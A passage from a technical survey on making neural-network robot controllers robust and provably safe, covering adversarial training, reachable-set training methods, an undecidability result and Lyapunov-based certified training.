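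The adversary is a second neural network trained by reinforcement learning to make the robot fall. Within realistic limits, it can change the requested walking speed and turning rate at every time step, shift the robot's estimate of its own tilt by up to 3 degrees, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the robot's feet. Extra rewards for tilting and shaking the robot guide the search until the adversary first makes the robot fall. A penalty on large weights keeps the attacks smooth, like real sensor errors, which do not jump between extremes.

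The adversary succeeded only when it combined at least two of the three kinds of attack. False commands combined with tilt errors of up to 3 degrees made the real robot lose its balance on flat ground, but it stayed balanced when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. The robot's actual estimation error came close to 3 degrees in an indoor test, so such failures could happen in normal use.

Ordinary tests would probably have missed these weaknesses. On a simpler controller, four standard push tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while a trained adversary made it fall every time. When 100 people with a background in robotics each attacked the same controller by joystick for five minutes, only three made it fall.

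To fine-tune the controller, Shi and colleagues continued the original training but gave each simulated robot a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They then trained a new adversary against the improved controller, but this adversary failed to make the robot fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. Fine-tuning changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s on all four types of terrain.

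Shi and colleagues warn that a high share of adversarial samples can make the controller too cautious, because these samples easily cause falls. A 5% share worked for this robot and adversary, but other systems may need a different one. An experiment with the simpler controller shows why the second attack needs a new adversary. The first adversary could push the robot in only one direction, and fine-tuning addressed that weakness. A new adversary that could push in both directions made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing in the direction that the fine-tuning had not covered.

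### The objection that safety training costs too much

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argue that training on worst cases can make a robot worse at its job. They study training on worst-case inputs to the network, such as camera images with tiny changes, rather than on starting states from which the whole trajectory fails. They distinguish three kinds of error:

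- A transient error affects a single input, while the network answers correctly for all inputs close to it.
- A systematic error affects all inputs.
- A conditional error affects one region of inputs, where the average loss is high, while it stays low elsewhere.

One training method adds a safety term to the ordinary loss. The user specifies sets of inputs, such as all distance measurements that mean an object is right in front of the robot, and a correct response for each set. Training then reduces the worst loss within each set as well as the average loss on the data.

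The theorem states that the expected loss is at least as high outside these sets as inside them. Training continues until the worst loss in every set is at most a threshold δ. The proof assumes that the average loss on the training data is at least δ and that the loss on new data is no lower. Since the average loss inside the sets is at most δ, the average outside them must be at least δ.

The assumption about δ therefore already contains most of the conclusion. The paper states that assumption for the whole training objective, including the safety term, but the proof requires it for the loss on the data alone. The theorem also compares inputs inside and outside the sets under the same network, so it does not prove that ordinary training would have done better outside them. The evidence for that comes mainly from the experiment.

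In the experiment, a wheeled robot followed a person at about one metre. A network turned 541 laser distance measurements into one of seven movements. The safety requirement was never to drive forwards when something was within 20 cm. Level 1 of this requirement applied if three neighbouring measurements were that short, level 2 applied if a single one was, and level 3 covered a wider range of values for the other measurements.

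| | Ordinary training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation data | 84.7% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 53.2% |
| Test scenarios completed, out of 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but Lechner and colleagues constructed measurements that made it drive towards a large object 10 cm away. The other networks were provably immune to this. The level 1 and 2 networks failed only while driving forwards, close to the border of the safety sets, which fits the prediction of conditional errors. The level 3 network reached only 57% accuracy even on its training data, so it had not learned the task.

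A second network recognised hand gestures that switched the robot on and off. Training against image changes of one brightness step left the number of harmful misreadings at two, but training against two steps raised it to 18. These misreadings occurred across all the scenarios, and the paper classifies them as transient.

A year later, in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods remove the problem. They trained 456 models for driving, gesture recognition and following a person, using larger networks, different architectures and improved training methods. They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. In simulated driving, most ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions, while no network trained against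 large image changes drove safely. In the follower task, no network with a safety guarantee reached the 80% accuracy the robot needs.

The gesture results are more favourable than this conclusion suggests. The best ordinary network had a test accuracy of 94.1% but resisted attacks on only 0.8% of validation images. The largest network, trained with an improved form of adversarial training, had a test accuracy of 88.9% and resisted attacks on 89.7%. Whether the added robustness justifies the lower accuracy depends on how often attacks occur and how much accuracy the task requires. The stated accuracy requirement for this robot is over 90% on validation data.

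The loss of ordinary performance is not inevitable. The walking robot became more robust with almost no change in tracking, and the car-following controller earned more reward after its repair. Neither result refutes Lechner and colleagues, because the methods differ. Shi and colleagues used a small share of attacks on a complete closed loop, and ReachECO changed commands only where a proof had failed. Both also measured ordinary performance after the repair, which would have revealed damage like that in the follower robot.

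### Testing a repaired controller

An overall success rate can hide forgetting. Suppose a controller succeeds from 900 of 1,000 test starts. After a repair, it succeeds from 80 of the 100 starts that had failed, but fails from 50 that used to work. The success rate rises from 90% to 93% despite the 50 new failures. Three separate measurements give a clearer picture.

To check that repairs preserve old successes, one can keep a fixed list of starts that worked before the first repair, add newly repaired starts to it, and recompute every exact robustness score after each repair. The lowest score matters as well as the number of failures, because a start whose score has dropped from 0.2 to 0.01 may fail after the next update. If some regions had proofs, they need to be verified again, and lost proofs should be reported separately from observed failures.

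A search for new failures should be run from scratch against the new weights, with random starts that were not used in training. If the search uses a learned adversary, the adversary should be retrained, and its attacks should include kinds that the repair did not cover.

A test of ordinary performance should simulate typical starting states and disturbances in the proportions expected in use, and measure what the user cares about, such as tracking error, time to reach the target and control effort. These measurements are needed because a controller that avoids every crash by never moving would pass a test of safety alone. The user should set a limit for each measurement before the repair and return to the previous weights if the new controller exceeds any limit.

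## Training on computed sets of reachable states

Most of the training methods described so far learn from individual trajectories, so the whole initial set X₀ has to be verified after training, and verification may fail. The methods in this section instead over-approximate the set of states the closed loop can reach from X₀, and adjust the weights until this set avoids the unsafe states and ends up inside the target. When training succeeds, the final computation already proves that every trajectory from X₀ meets both conditions.

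The lowest score in a finite sample of starting states is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, while the score of a computed set is a lower bound. For example, if the computed positions of a car at some step run from 17.5 to 22.5 m and a wall is at 25 m, every trajectory is at least 2.5 m from the wall at that step. Training on computed sets raises this guaranteed margin.

### Loose bounds can train the wrong controller

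The simplest way to compute such a set is interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. Take the plant x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) with the controller u = −0.4x, and let X₀ run from −1 to 1. The closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the true set halves in width at every step. Interval arithmetic puts 0.9x between −0.9 and 0.9 and u between −0.4 and 0.4, then adds the limits to get ±1.3. Reaching the upper limit of 1.3 would require u = 0.4 at x = 1, where the controller gives −0.4. After five steps the computed set is ±3.71, while the true set is ±0.031.

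Such bounds do even more harm in training. With u = −kx, the true set after one step is ±|0.9 − k|, so the best gain is k = 0.9. The computed set is ±(0.9 + |k|), which is smallest at k = 0, so gradient descent on these bounds would drive the gain to zero and the controller would apply no input.

Useful bounds have to account for how u depends on x. CROWN, a method for bounding the output of neural networks, does this with two linear functions of the input, one below the output and one above it. For the controller u = −0.4x, both functions are −0.4x, and adding 0.9x gives exactly 0.5x.

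A ReLU makes the bounds inexact. Let the controller be u = −0.8·max(x, 0), with x again between −1 and 1. Over this range, max(x, 0) lies between the lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. The command therefore lies between −0.4x − 0.4 and −0.4x, and the next state between 0.5x − 0.4 and 0.5x. The computed set runs from −0.9 to 0.5, while the true set runs from −0.9 to 0.1 and interval arithmetic gives −1.7 to 0.9. Using x instead of x/2 as the lower line would give the exact upper limit of 0.1. In a deep network, CROWN works backward from the output, replacing each layer with such lines until the bounds depend only on the input.

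Zonotopes keep the same dependence in a different form. A zonotope is the set of all points c + g₁z₁ + … + g_m z_m, where c and the g's are fixed vectors and each z ranges from −1 to 1. In the first example, x = z and u = −0.4z share z, so the next state is 0.5z. Zonotopes also preserve dependence between the state variables. A box loses this information, which causes the wrapping effect.

### From estimated gradients to differentiable bounds

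Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, treated the program that computes the reachable sets as a black box. They give each result a safety number and a goal number:

- The safety number is the squared distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set or, if they overlap, minus the size of the overlap.
- The goal number is the size of the overlap with the goal or, if there is none, minus the squared distance to the goal.

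The controller is trained to make both positive. A second version uses Wasserstein distances, which measure how far points spread evenly over the last reachable set would have to move to be spread evenly over the goal or the unsafe set.

To estimate a gradient, the algorithm shifts the weights by a small random amount p in both directions, computes both reachable sets, and divides the difference between their scores by 2p. The printed update subtracts the gradient of the safety number, but a higher number is safer, so an implementation has to add it instead.

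A positive safety number proves that all of X₀ is safe, but a positive goal number does not prove that the system reaches the goal from all of X₀. The number is positive whenever the computed set overlaps the goal, and the overlap may contain only states the system cannot reach. Wang and colleagues therefore divide X₀ into pieces after training and keep those for which the program proves the full specification.

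In one experiment, a network with two hidden neurons was trained to steer a Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, past an unsafe box to a goal. The initial set was a square with sides of 0.02. Training took about 55 updates of 86 seconds each. Tighter bounds reduced the number of updates to 40 but lengthened each to 115 seconds, so the total time was about the same. One controller was trained on Wasserstein distances and another on a different kind of distance. Both succeeded in all 500 simulated trajectories, but the proof covered the whole initial set for the Wasserstein controller and only 60% of it for the other.

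In a second task, a car had to avoid getting too close to the one ahead and then settle back to a larger distance. A controller trained by reinforcement learning succeeded from 99.8% of the simulated starts, but its computed reachable sets became too large to be useful after about ten steps. A linear controller trained on reachable sets succeeded from all of them, with a proof that covers reaching the goal but not staying there. With the printed weights from training on geometric distances, the car settles at a distance of about 156, just outside the goal range of 145 to 155.

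Wang and colleagues could not train a neural network for this whole task. The bounds grew so loose that changing the weights no longer changed the computed set, so training had no gradient to use. Instead, they used a network for the first six steps, to avoid a collision, and a linear controller after that.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, replaced the estimated gradients with exact ones. CROWN's bounds are differentiable functions of the weights, so backpropagation can pass through the whole chain of computed boxes. The loss adds up several terms:

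- the distance from the centre of each box to the centre of the goal
- the overlap of each box with the goal and with the obstacles
- the volume of each box
- the change in the box's limits from one step to the next, late in the trajectory

The first term is needed because the overlap with the goal gives no gradient while the box is far away. Overlap with the goal should lower the loss and overlap with an obstacle should raise it, but the weights printed for one experiment have the opposite signs.

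The volume term encourages controllers whose reachable sets are easy to bound. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers for a unicycle, a simple vehicle model with a position and a heading, using a volume-term weight of 4 for one and 0.05 for the other. The vehicles behaved almost identically, but the computed boxes were much smaller with the larger weight.

The last term is meant to make the boxes stop moving. In one experiment, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22, so a vehicle in the box at step 22 can never leave it. This is the same induction that Dutta and colleagues use for region stability, with a single step between the two sets. But the box was 5.5 units long and the goal was only 1 unit long, so the proof shows only that the vehicle stays near the goal.

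A separate check proves success by confirming that no box touches an obstacle and, for arrival, that some box lies entirely inside the goal. No particular value of the loss separates success from failure, and in two of the experiments it ended at 1,293 and 2,382. Even when the centres of the box and the goal are close, part of the box can still stick out of the goal.

With a network of 64 hidden neurons, none of the unicycle's boxes touched an obstacle during the 24 steps to the goal. A linear controller with a constant term also avoided the obstacles in simulation, but its boxes overlapped one of them. The largest system was a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, whose boxes stayed clear of two obstacles for 20 steps. Chaudhury and colleagues give no success rates. Training on the oscillator took 45 seconds, while the method with estimated gradients took 188 seconds when they ran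 it themselves. That method did not work well on the unicycle.

### Exact sets for ReLU networks

Boxes and linear bounds describe convex sets, but the safe region around an obstacle usually isn't convex. In *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, Chung and Kousik (2025) used hybrid zonotopes, which can describe such regions. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with extra variables that can only be −1 or 1, plus linear equations that link the variables. Each combination of the extra variables' values selects one convex piece of the set. Because a ReLU has two linear pieces, a hybrid zonotope can describe the output set of a ReLU network exactly, and the size of the description grows linearly with the number of neurons.

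The loss is 1 − r, where r is the factor by which the input set must be scaled for the output set to just touch the unsafe set. Suppose the inputs run from −1 to 1, the network outputs 2x, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. Then r is 0.75 and the loss is 0.25. If training changes the output to 1.2x, r rises to 1.25 and the loss falls to −0.25. A negative loss proves that the original input set is safe.

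Finding r exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose solution may not change when the weights change slightly. Chung and Kousik therefore let the binary variables take any value between their two allowed values during training, which turns the problem into a linear program with useful gradients. Every five updates, they solve a mixed-integer program to check whether the output set still touches the unsafe set.

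They first tested this on single networks without a plant. Training a network to avoid the unsafe set took 0.1 seconds with 10 neurons and 48 seconds with 240, whereas their earlier method took 27 minutes with 20. Surprisingly, the exact check took only 0.3 seconds for the largest network. Nearly all the time went into computing gradients, and doubling the network from 120 to 240 neurons made each update take ten times as long. All these times come from single runs.

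The first control task was to keep a double integrator inside a non-convex region. To prove that a controller does this, it is enough to show that one step from anywhere in the region ends inside it. Training found a safe controller, but it was very sensitive to its settings and failed with a higher learning rate or a simpler optimiser.

In the second task, a network chose the two parameters of a drifting manoeuvre that had to bring a car into a parking space. A second network predicted the car's position from these parameters and the time. Because time was one of the inputs, the computed set covered the entire manoeuvre rather than a series of sampled instants. Training took 14 seconds.

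### Keeping the dependence from step to step

Chaudhury and colleagues apply CROWN to the controller and plant together, which keeps the relation between state and command within a step. But they enclose the result in a box before the next step, which discards the relation between state variables.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* presents DiffReach, a tool that carries the relation from one step to the next. It describes each set by a linear function plus an interval for the remaining error. In the ReLU example above, the two bounds on the command have the same slope, so the command is −0.4x − 0.2 and the next state is 0.5x − 0.2, each give or take 0.2. DiffReach always makes CROWN use equal slopes, so the result has the same form as the input and can go straight into the next step. For plants described by differential equations,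 the computed sets also cover the times between commands.

The network is trained to imitate an existing controller, with a penalty on the sum of the computed sets' widths. Chaudhury and colleagues use the product of the widths instead, which can be small even when a set is long and thin. An untrained network can produce enormous sets over a long horizon, so training starts with single steps and gradually lengthens the horizon.

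The experiments used a robot that pushes a T-shaped object and a quadrotor with 12 state variables. On 1,000 random initial sets, the penalty made the computed sets much tighter and the tracking only slightly worse. The loss does not include goals or obstacles. An MPC planner handles them at run time, using the same sets to evaluate candidate plans. With large disturbances, this combination succeeded more often than ordinary planning with ordinarily trained networks. On a real robot arm, the planner ran about ten times a second.

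### Deciding in advance which weights are safe

Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, do the reachability calculation before training. They use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine, so its command is u = Kx + b, with K and b depending on the region. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into cells, and the permitted values of K and b into groups.
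2. For each cell and group, over-approximate where the plant can be one step later, from any state in the cell and with any controller in the group.
3. Mark the obstacles as unsafe. Then mark every cell in which each group might lead to an unsafe cell, and repeat until no new cells appear.
4. Choose a safe group for each remaining cell and train a small network for that cell.
5. Change the output layer so that all the network's affine pieces in the cell belong to the chosen group, while keeping the change in its commands small. This is a linear program.

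For example, let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with an obstacle beyond x = 3 and two cells, one from 1 to 2 and the other from 2 to 3. Group A contains the controllers u = −kx and group B the controllers u = kx, with k between 0 and 0.5. The cell from 2 to 3 must use group A, which keeps the next state between 1 and 3, because group B could take it as far as 4.5. The cell from 1 to 2 can use either group. If training gives the network for the cell from 2 to 3 a piece with u = 0.1x, the last step replaces that piece with a member of group A, such as u = 0.

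The finished controller is safe for all time from every remaining cell, regardless of how training went. Sun and Shoukry choose the groups that can bring the largest part of each cell closer to the goal, but they need a separate check to prove that the controller reaches it. If that check fails, they can retrain only the local networks responsible. Because the command can jump at the border between two cells, the controller can also steer safely around either side of a post in the road.

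They tested the method on a wheeled robot with three state variables. Networks with up to three layers of 128 neurons, trained on the same data by ordinary imitation learning, all steered the robot into obstacles from some starting states. The new controller avoided obstacles from those states, as its proof guarantees.

The method is slow when there are many cells. Sun and Shoukry write that the running time grows linearly with the number of cells, but in their measurements, doubling the cells roughly quadrupled the time needed to compute the possible transitions between them, which is the largest part of the calculation. For a simple linear system, increasing the number of state variables from two to ten raised the number of cells from 69 to 17,664 and the time for this part from under a second to 2.7 hours.

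The table compares one controller from each approach.

| | System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Training time | What the computed sets prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Oscillator | 2 | 2 | about 79 min | reaches the goal safely |
| Chaudhury and colleagues | Simplified quadrotor | 6 | 96 | 3,000 updates, time not given | no collision for 20 steps |
| Chung and Kousik | Double integrator | 2 | 3 | 13 s | stays in the safe region forever |
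| *Parallel Differentiable Reachability* | Quadrotor | 12 | 128 | not given | limits on the state over a finite time |
| Sun and Shoukry | Wheeled robot | 3 | 4 per cell, 400 cells | about 16 min, including the cell calculations | no collision, forever |

### A question that no algorithm can always answer

Better bounds and faster computers cannot prevent every failed proof. Schilling and Zimmermann prove in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every closed loop with a ReLU network, whether it ever reaches a given target set from some state in X₀. This holds even if X₀ contains a single state and the plant only turns the command into the next state.

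The proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple computer whose program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will eventually stop. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that carries out one step of a given program. The three state variables are the current line number and the two counters, and the target is the set of states at the program's last line. To execute the right instruction, the network has to recognise the line number n, which takes only a few ReLUs. For example, the expression

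max(0, max(0, n − m + 1) − 2·max(0, n − m))

equals 1 if n = m and 0 at every other whole number. The closed loop repeats the network's calculation, so it reaches the target exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always decide the first question would also decide the second, which is impossible.

With a single starting state, reaching the target from some start is the same as reaching it from every start, so reachability as defined for controllers is also undecidable. The same construction shows that region stability is undecidable. Once the program reaches its last line, the network leaves the state unchanged, so if the system enters the target, it stays there forever.

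The theorem rules out a method that works for every closed loop and an unlimited number of steps. One can still prove a particular controller correct, and the inductions described above do this for infinitely many steps. The theorem also doesn't apply when the number of steps is fixed. If the plant is piecewise affine and the sets have flat sides, an algorithm can compute exactly where a ReLU network takes the system in that many steps, though this may take very long. Checking one step, then two, and so on will eventually discover that the target is reachable from some start if it is, but may run forever if it isn't. Schilling and Zimmermann prove that such a search works for a broad class of plants, including those that switch between several linear modes.

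### What the tools can verify

In practice, the first obstacle is usually that the computed sets are too loose. DiffReach's sets for the quadrotor with a neural network controller had a median volume 1.9 times that of sets estimated from simulations. Over a horizon five times as long, the factor rose to 18.6, excluding the 42% of cases in which the computed volume became infinite. Splitting each initial set into eight parts lowered the factor to 6.2 and the share of infinite volumes to 24%.

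Another remedy, used in FABRIC by Akinwande and colleagues, is to stop the forward calculation early and combine it with a backward one. To prove arrival, the backward calculation finds a set of states from which the system is certain to reach the goal, and the forward set must lie inside it. To prove safety, it finds all the states that might lead to an unsafe state, and the forward set must not overlap them. Any approximation must therefore underestimate the first set and overestimate the second.

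Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with forward calculation alone on three systems, each in three sizes. TORA is a cart on a spring, stabilised by a rotating weight. The unicycle task lasts 50 steps, and FABRIC calculates the last three backwards. The attitude task has six state variables and lasts ten steps, and FABRIC calculates the last two backwards.

| | Forward only, arrival and safety | FABRIC, arrival | FABRIC, safety |
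|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2–3 s | 10–17 s | 6–9 s |
| Unicycle | 19–49 min | 4–6 min | 4–7 min |
| Attitude | 97–120 min | 122–178 min | 58–70 min |

One forward calculation checks both properties, so a fair comparison uses the sum of FABRIC's two running times. By this total, FABRIC was two to four times faster on the unicycle and about half as fast on the attitude task. FABRIC also requires the user to choose where its two calculations meet.

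The forward method that Akinwande and colleagues use took two hours for ten steps of a system with six variables, while DiffReach bounded 100 steps of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, in 0.2 seconds. The forward method solves mixed-integer programs to get tight bounds, whereas DiffReach uses fast matrix operations and gets looser ones. On a robot arm with ten joints, DiffReach's bounds on the position of the hand were nearly twice as wide as those found by simulation. The quadrotors also started from a small region, with an uncertainty of 0.05 in each position and speed, and flew for only two seconds.

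The number of state variables therefore does not reliably predict whether a proof will succeed. The spacecraft docking task has only four, yet no tool in the 2025 competition could fully certify it. The size of the initial set, the number of steps and how loose the bounds can be while still proving the specification matter at least as much.

A computed set is also only as reliable as the plant model. For the drifting car, Chung and Kousik enlarged the obstacles by the largest prediction error they found by sampling, which may have missed larger errors. Sun and Shoukry allowed for a bounded disturbance when they moved from simulation to a small real car. DiffReach's guarantees for the T-pushing robot apply to a learned model of how the object moves.

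## Training for region stability with Lyapunov functions

Bounds on reachable sets computed step by step loosen as the horizon grows. A Lyapunov function avoids this problem. It assigns every state x a number V(x), much like the energy of a pendulum with friction, and the proof only has to show that V decreases in a single step from every state in some region. The same argument applies at every later step, so the proof covers unlimited time.

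An earlier example mapped (x, y) to ((x + y)/2, (y − x)/2), and boxes computed one step at a time never shrank. The next value of V = x² + y² is ((x + y)² + (y − x)²)/4 = (x² + y²)/2. V halves at every step from every state, so all trajectories converge to the origin.

The usual conditions refer to an equilibrium x*, a state that the closed loop maps to itself:

- V(x*) = 0, and V is positive everywhere else.
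- V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x(t)), for a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1% of its initial value within 44 steps.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to x*. For the closed loop x(t+1) = x(t)³ and the equilibrium 0, it is the open interval (−1, 1). For most systems nobody can write it down exactly, so people instead prove that a certain region, called the certified region, lies inside it. This is usually the set of states with V(x) < ρ for some number ρ. The controller meets its specification if X₀ lies in the certified region.

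A verifier can check the decrease of V only over a bounded box B, and a trajectory may leave B while V is still falling. Let B be the square from −1 to 1 in both directions and V = x² + 10y². A step from (0.9, 0.3) to (1.2, 0) lowers V from 1.71 to 1.44, but the new state is outside B, where V may rise again. Earlier methods therefore accepted only regions V < ρ that fit inside B. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also accepts the part of a larger region that lies inside B, provided that no state in that part leaves B in one step. In the paper's example, both state variables shrink by 10% per step and V = x² + y². The old rule certifies a circle that fills 79% of the square, and the new one certifies the whole square. With six state variables, the old rule would certify only 8% of the corresponding box.

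### Stability at a point and in a region

Region stability is a weaker requirement than convergence to a point. In the closed loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.1, the state's distance from 0.2 halves at every step, so every trajectory eventually enters the target set T = [−0.3, 0.3] and stays there. But V = x² does not satisfy the usual Lyapunov conditions, because V rises from 0.01 to 0.0225 when the state moves from 0.1 to 0.15.

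The function (x − 0.2)² would work, but to choose it one has to know where the closed loop settles, and that point can move whenever training changes the weights. Podelski and Wagner's heating system has no such point at all. Two weaker conditions are enough for region stability, as long as V has a lower limit and trajectories stay where the conditions hold:

- From every state outside T, V falls by at least a fixed amount ζ.
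- T maps into itself, meaning that from every state in T the next state is also in T.

In the example, T maps into the interval from −0.05 to 0.25. Outside T, V = x² is above 0.09 and falls by at least 0.0275 per step. A trajectory from x = 1 starts with V = 1, so it must enter T within 34 steps, and it actually enters in three. The second condition is the one-step case of Dutta and colleagues' induction.

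To guarantee that the state reaches T, V must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step outside T. Suppose the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.15. T maps into itself, and from x = 1, V = x² falls at every step, but the state approaches 0.3, the edge of T, without ever entering T.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) explains why stability at an equilibrium point implies region stability if the point lies in the interior of T. Some small ball around the equilibrium then lies inside T, and a stable system that comes close enough to the equilibrium stays in this ball from then on.

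Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, adopted conditions like the weaker ones because of a numerical problem. Near an equilibrium, V and its decrease both approach zero, so a verifier with slightly loose bounds cannot confirm that V falls. They therefore require V to be positive and to fall by at least ζ only outside a small cube, which extends a distance ε from the equilibrium along each axis. They prove that the system enters the cube after at most about V(x(0))/ζ steps. It may leave again, but it keeps returning, and V never exceeds c·ε after the first entry. If all states with V ≤ c·ε lie inside T, this proves region stability even when T does not map into itself.

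The constant c depends on how steeply V, the plant and the controller can change. If their slopes are at most 5, 2 and 10, and the controller gives exactly the right command at the equilibrium, then c = 5 · 2 · 10 = 100. A cube with ε = 0.001 guarantees only V ≤ 0.1.

### Training the controller and the function together

A person can guess V for a simple system, but for a neural network controller it is usually easier to train V too. Yang and colleagues build some of the conditions into the formulas for the controller and V. If φ is the controller network and u* is the command that holds the system at x*, the controller outputs φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, clipped to the actuator limits. This equals u* at x* for any weights. They also construct V to be zero at x* and positive everywhere else.

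Training then has to make V fall. With x′ for the next state, the violation at a state x is

min( ρ − V(x), max(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0) + c₀ · H(x′) )

where H(x′) measures how far x′ lies outside B and c₀ is a positive weight. The result is positive only if x lies inside the region V < ρ and breaks a condition. For example, if ρ = 1, κ = 0.1 and V goes from 0.5 to 0.48 within B, the violation is 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03. A state with V = 1.2 cannot have a positive violation, because it is outside the region. Each round of training has four steps:

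1. Search the boundary of B for the lowest value of V, and set ρ to a multiple of it.
2. Draw random states in B and move them towards larger violations by projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps and returns any state that leaves B to the nearest point of B.
3. Add the resulting states to the training data.
4. Adjust the weights of the controller and of V to reduce the violations in the data.

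The loss in step 4 also includes a penalty for chosen states that lie outside the region. Without it, training could make V large everywhere, which would leave almost no states in the region and so almost no violations. Another penalty keeps the weights small, which makes the functions less steep and easier to bound.

After training, the α,β-CROWN verifier attempts the proof by branch-and-bound. It computes CROWN's linear bounds over B and, if they are too loose, splits B into smaller boxes and recomputes the bounds on each. Repeating this for different values of ρ gives the largest region it can verify.

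The search in step 2 looks for states that violate a one-step condition, whereas falsification as described so far looks for trajectories that fail. Each evaluation takes only one step of the plant, so the gradient cannot vanish or explode over a long horizon. However, the trajectory from a violating state may still succeed. In the example with V = x², the state 0.1 violates the usual conditions, yet its trajectory stays in T forever. Training can remove such a violation by changing V without changing the controller.

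### Training on the bounds themselves

The proof can take hours even when the search finds no more violations, because the training doesn't encourage tight bounds. Shi, Li and colleagues therefore train on the bounds in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024, revised 2026). They divide B into boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjust the weights until the bounds fall to zero or below. After each pass through the data, they split every box that still has a positive bound, choosing the direction that lowers the loss most.

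For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million during 1.5 hours of training, and 95.6% of the final boxes needed no further splitting. The verifier then starts from these boxes instead of from B.

The table gives the size of each certified region, with the time for the proof in brackets. α,β-CROWN carried out all the proofs.

| | State variables | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
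|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor | 2 | 53 (11 s) | 239 (33 s) | 505 (1.8 s) |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 14.4 (12 s) | 18.3 (39 s) | 20.8 (3 s) |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 0.037 (2.2 min) | – | 1.35 (2.7 s) |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | – | 3.29 (1.1 h) | 54.4 (49 s) |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | – | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ (8.9 h) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ (0.8 h) |

In the last row, the controller receives only six distance measurements, and another network estimates the state from them. Four of the eight state variables are estimation errors. Without the boxes from training, the verifier had not finished this proof after 12 hours.

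Comparing volumes exaggerates the differences between methods when there are many state variables. The last region is 164 times as large as its predecessor, but an eight-dimensional region grows that much if it becomes 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The last region still fills only about 0.1% of the box B, and the region for the quadrotor without lidar fills about 1%. Whether the certified region contains X₀ therefore matters more than its volume.

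Proofs of this kind are now a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a planar quadrotor whose dynamics are a ReLU network, and tools must verify the stability condition in randomly chosen rings c₁ < V < c₂. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) shows that a user can sometimes certify a region larger than the training domain without retraining.

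### Finding the edge of the region of attraction

If B is too small, it limits the certified region, and if it is too large, most training states lie where the controller has no chance of success. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* adjusts the box during training, with the help of a theorem by Zubov. The theorem describes a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium, stays below 1 throughout the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its edge. For a system in continuous time, one such function is

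W(x) = tanh( a · ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt )

with the integral taken over the whole trajectory from x, and with positive constants a and p. If the trajectory converges quickly enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If the trajectory never converges, the integral is infinite and W equals 1.

For example, suppose the state x changes at the rate −x + x³. It converges to 0 from every starting point between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the formula gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²). This is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9, and 1 at x = 1, where the region of attraction ends.

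In the first stage of training, a network learns W together with the controller. Half of the training states are inside the estimated region, and half are where W is close to 1. Random sampling would rarely produce this mix, because the final region for the pole on a cart fills less than 1% of the training box. The box starts small, and training regularly enlarges it to include the farthest states that converging trajectories pass through. The second stage searches for violations and trains on them, as Yang and colleagues do.

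The final proof excludes a small set around the equilibrium. If V decreases along trajectories wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and no trajectory in the larger set V ≤ c₂ can leave the training box, then every trajectory that starts in the larger set enters the smaller set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. If the smaller set lies inside T, the system is region stable for trajectories starting in the larger set.

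The method gave much larger regions than its predecessors, but the strength of the evidence falls as the number of state variables grows:

| | State variables | Average size of region | Strongest evidence of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a weak motor | 2 | 1,169 | Proof in 4 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 306 | Proof in 21 h |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 6.6 million | A gradient search found no violations |
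| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 1.2 billion | Over a million simulated trajectories converged |

The verifier also proved, in 58 hours, that the planar quadrotor never leaves the set V ≤ 0.2, but this does not prove that it converges. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, the search often still found violations after long training.

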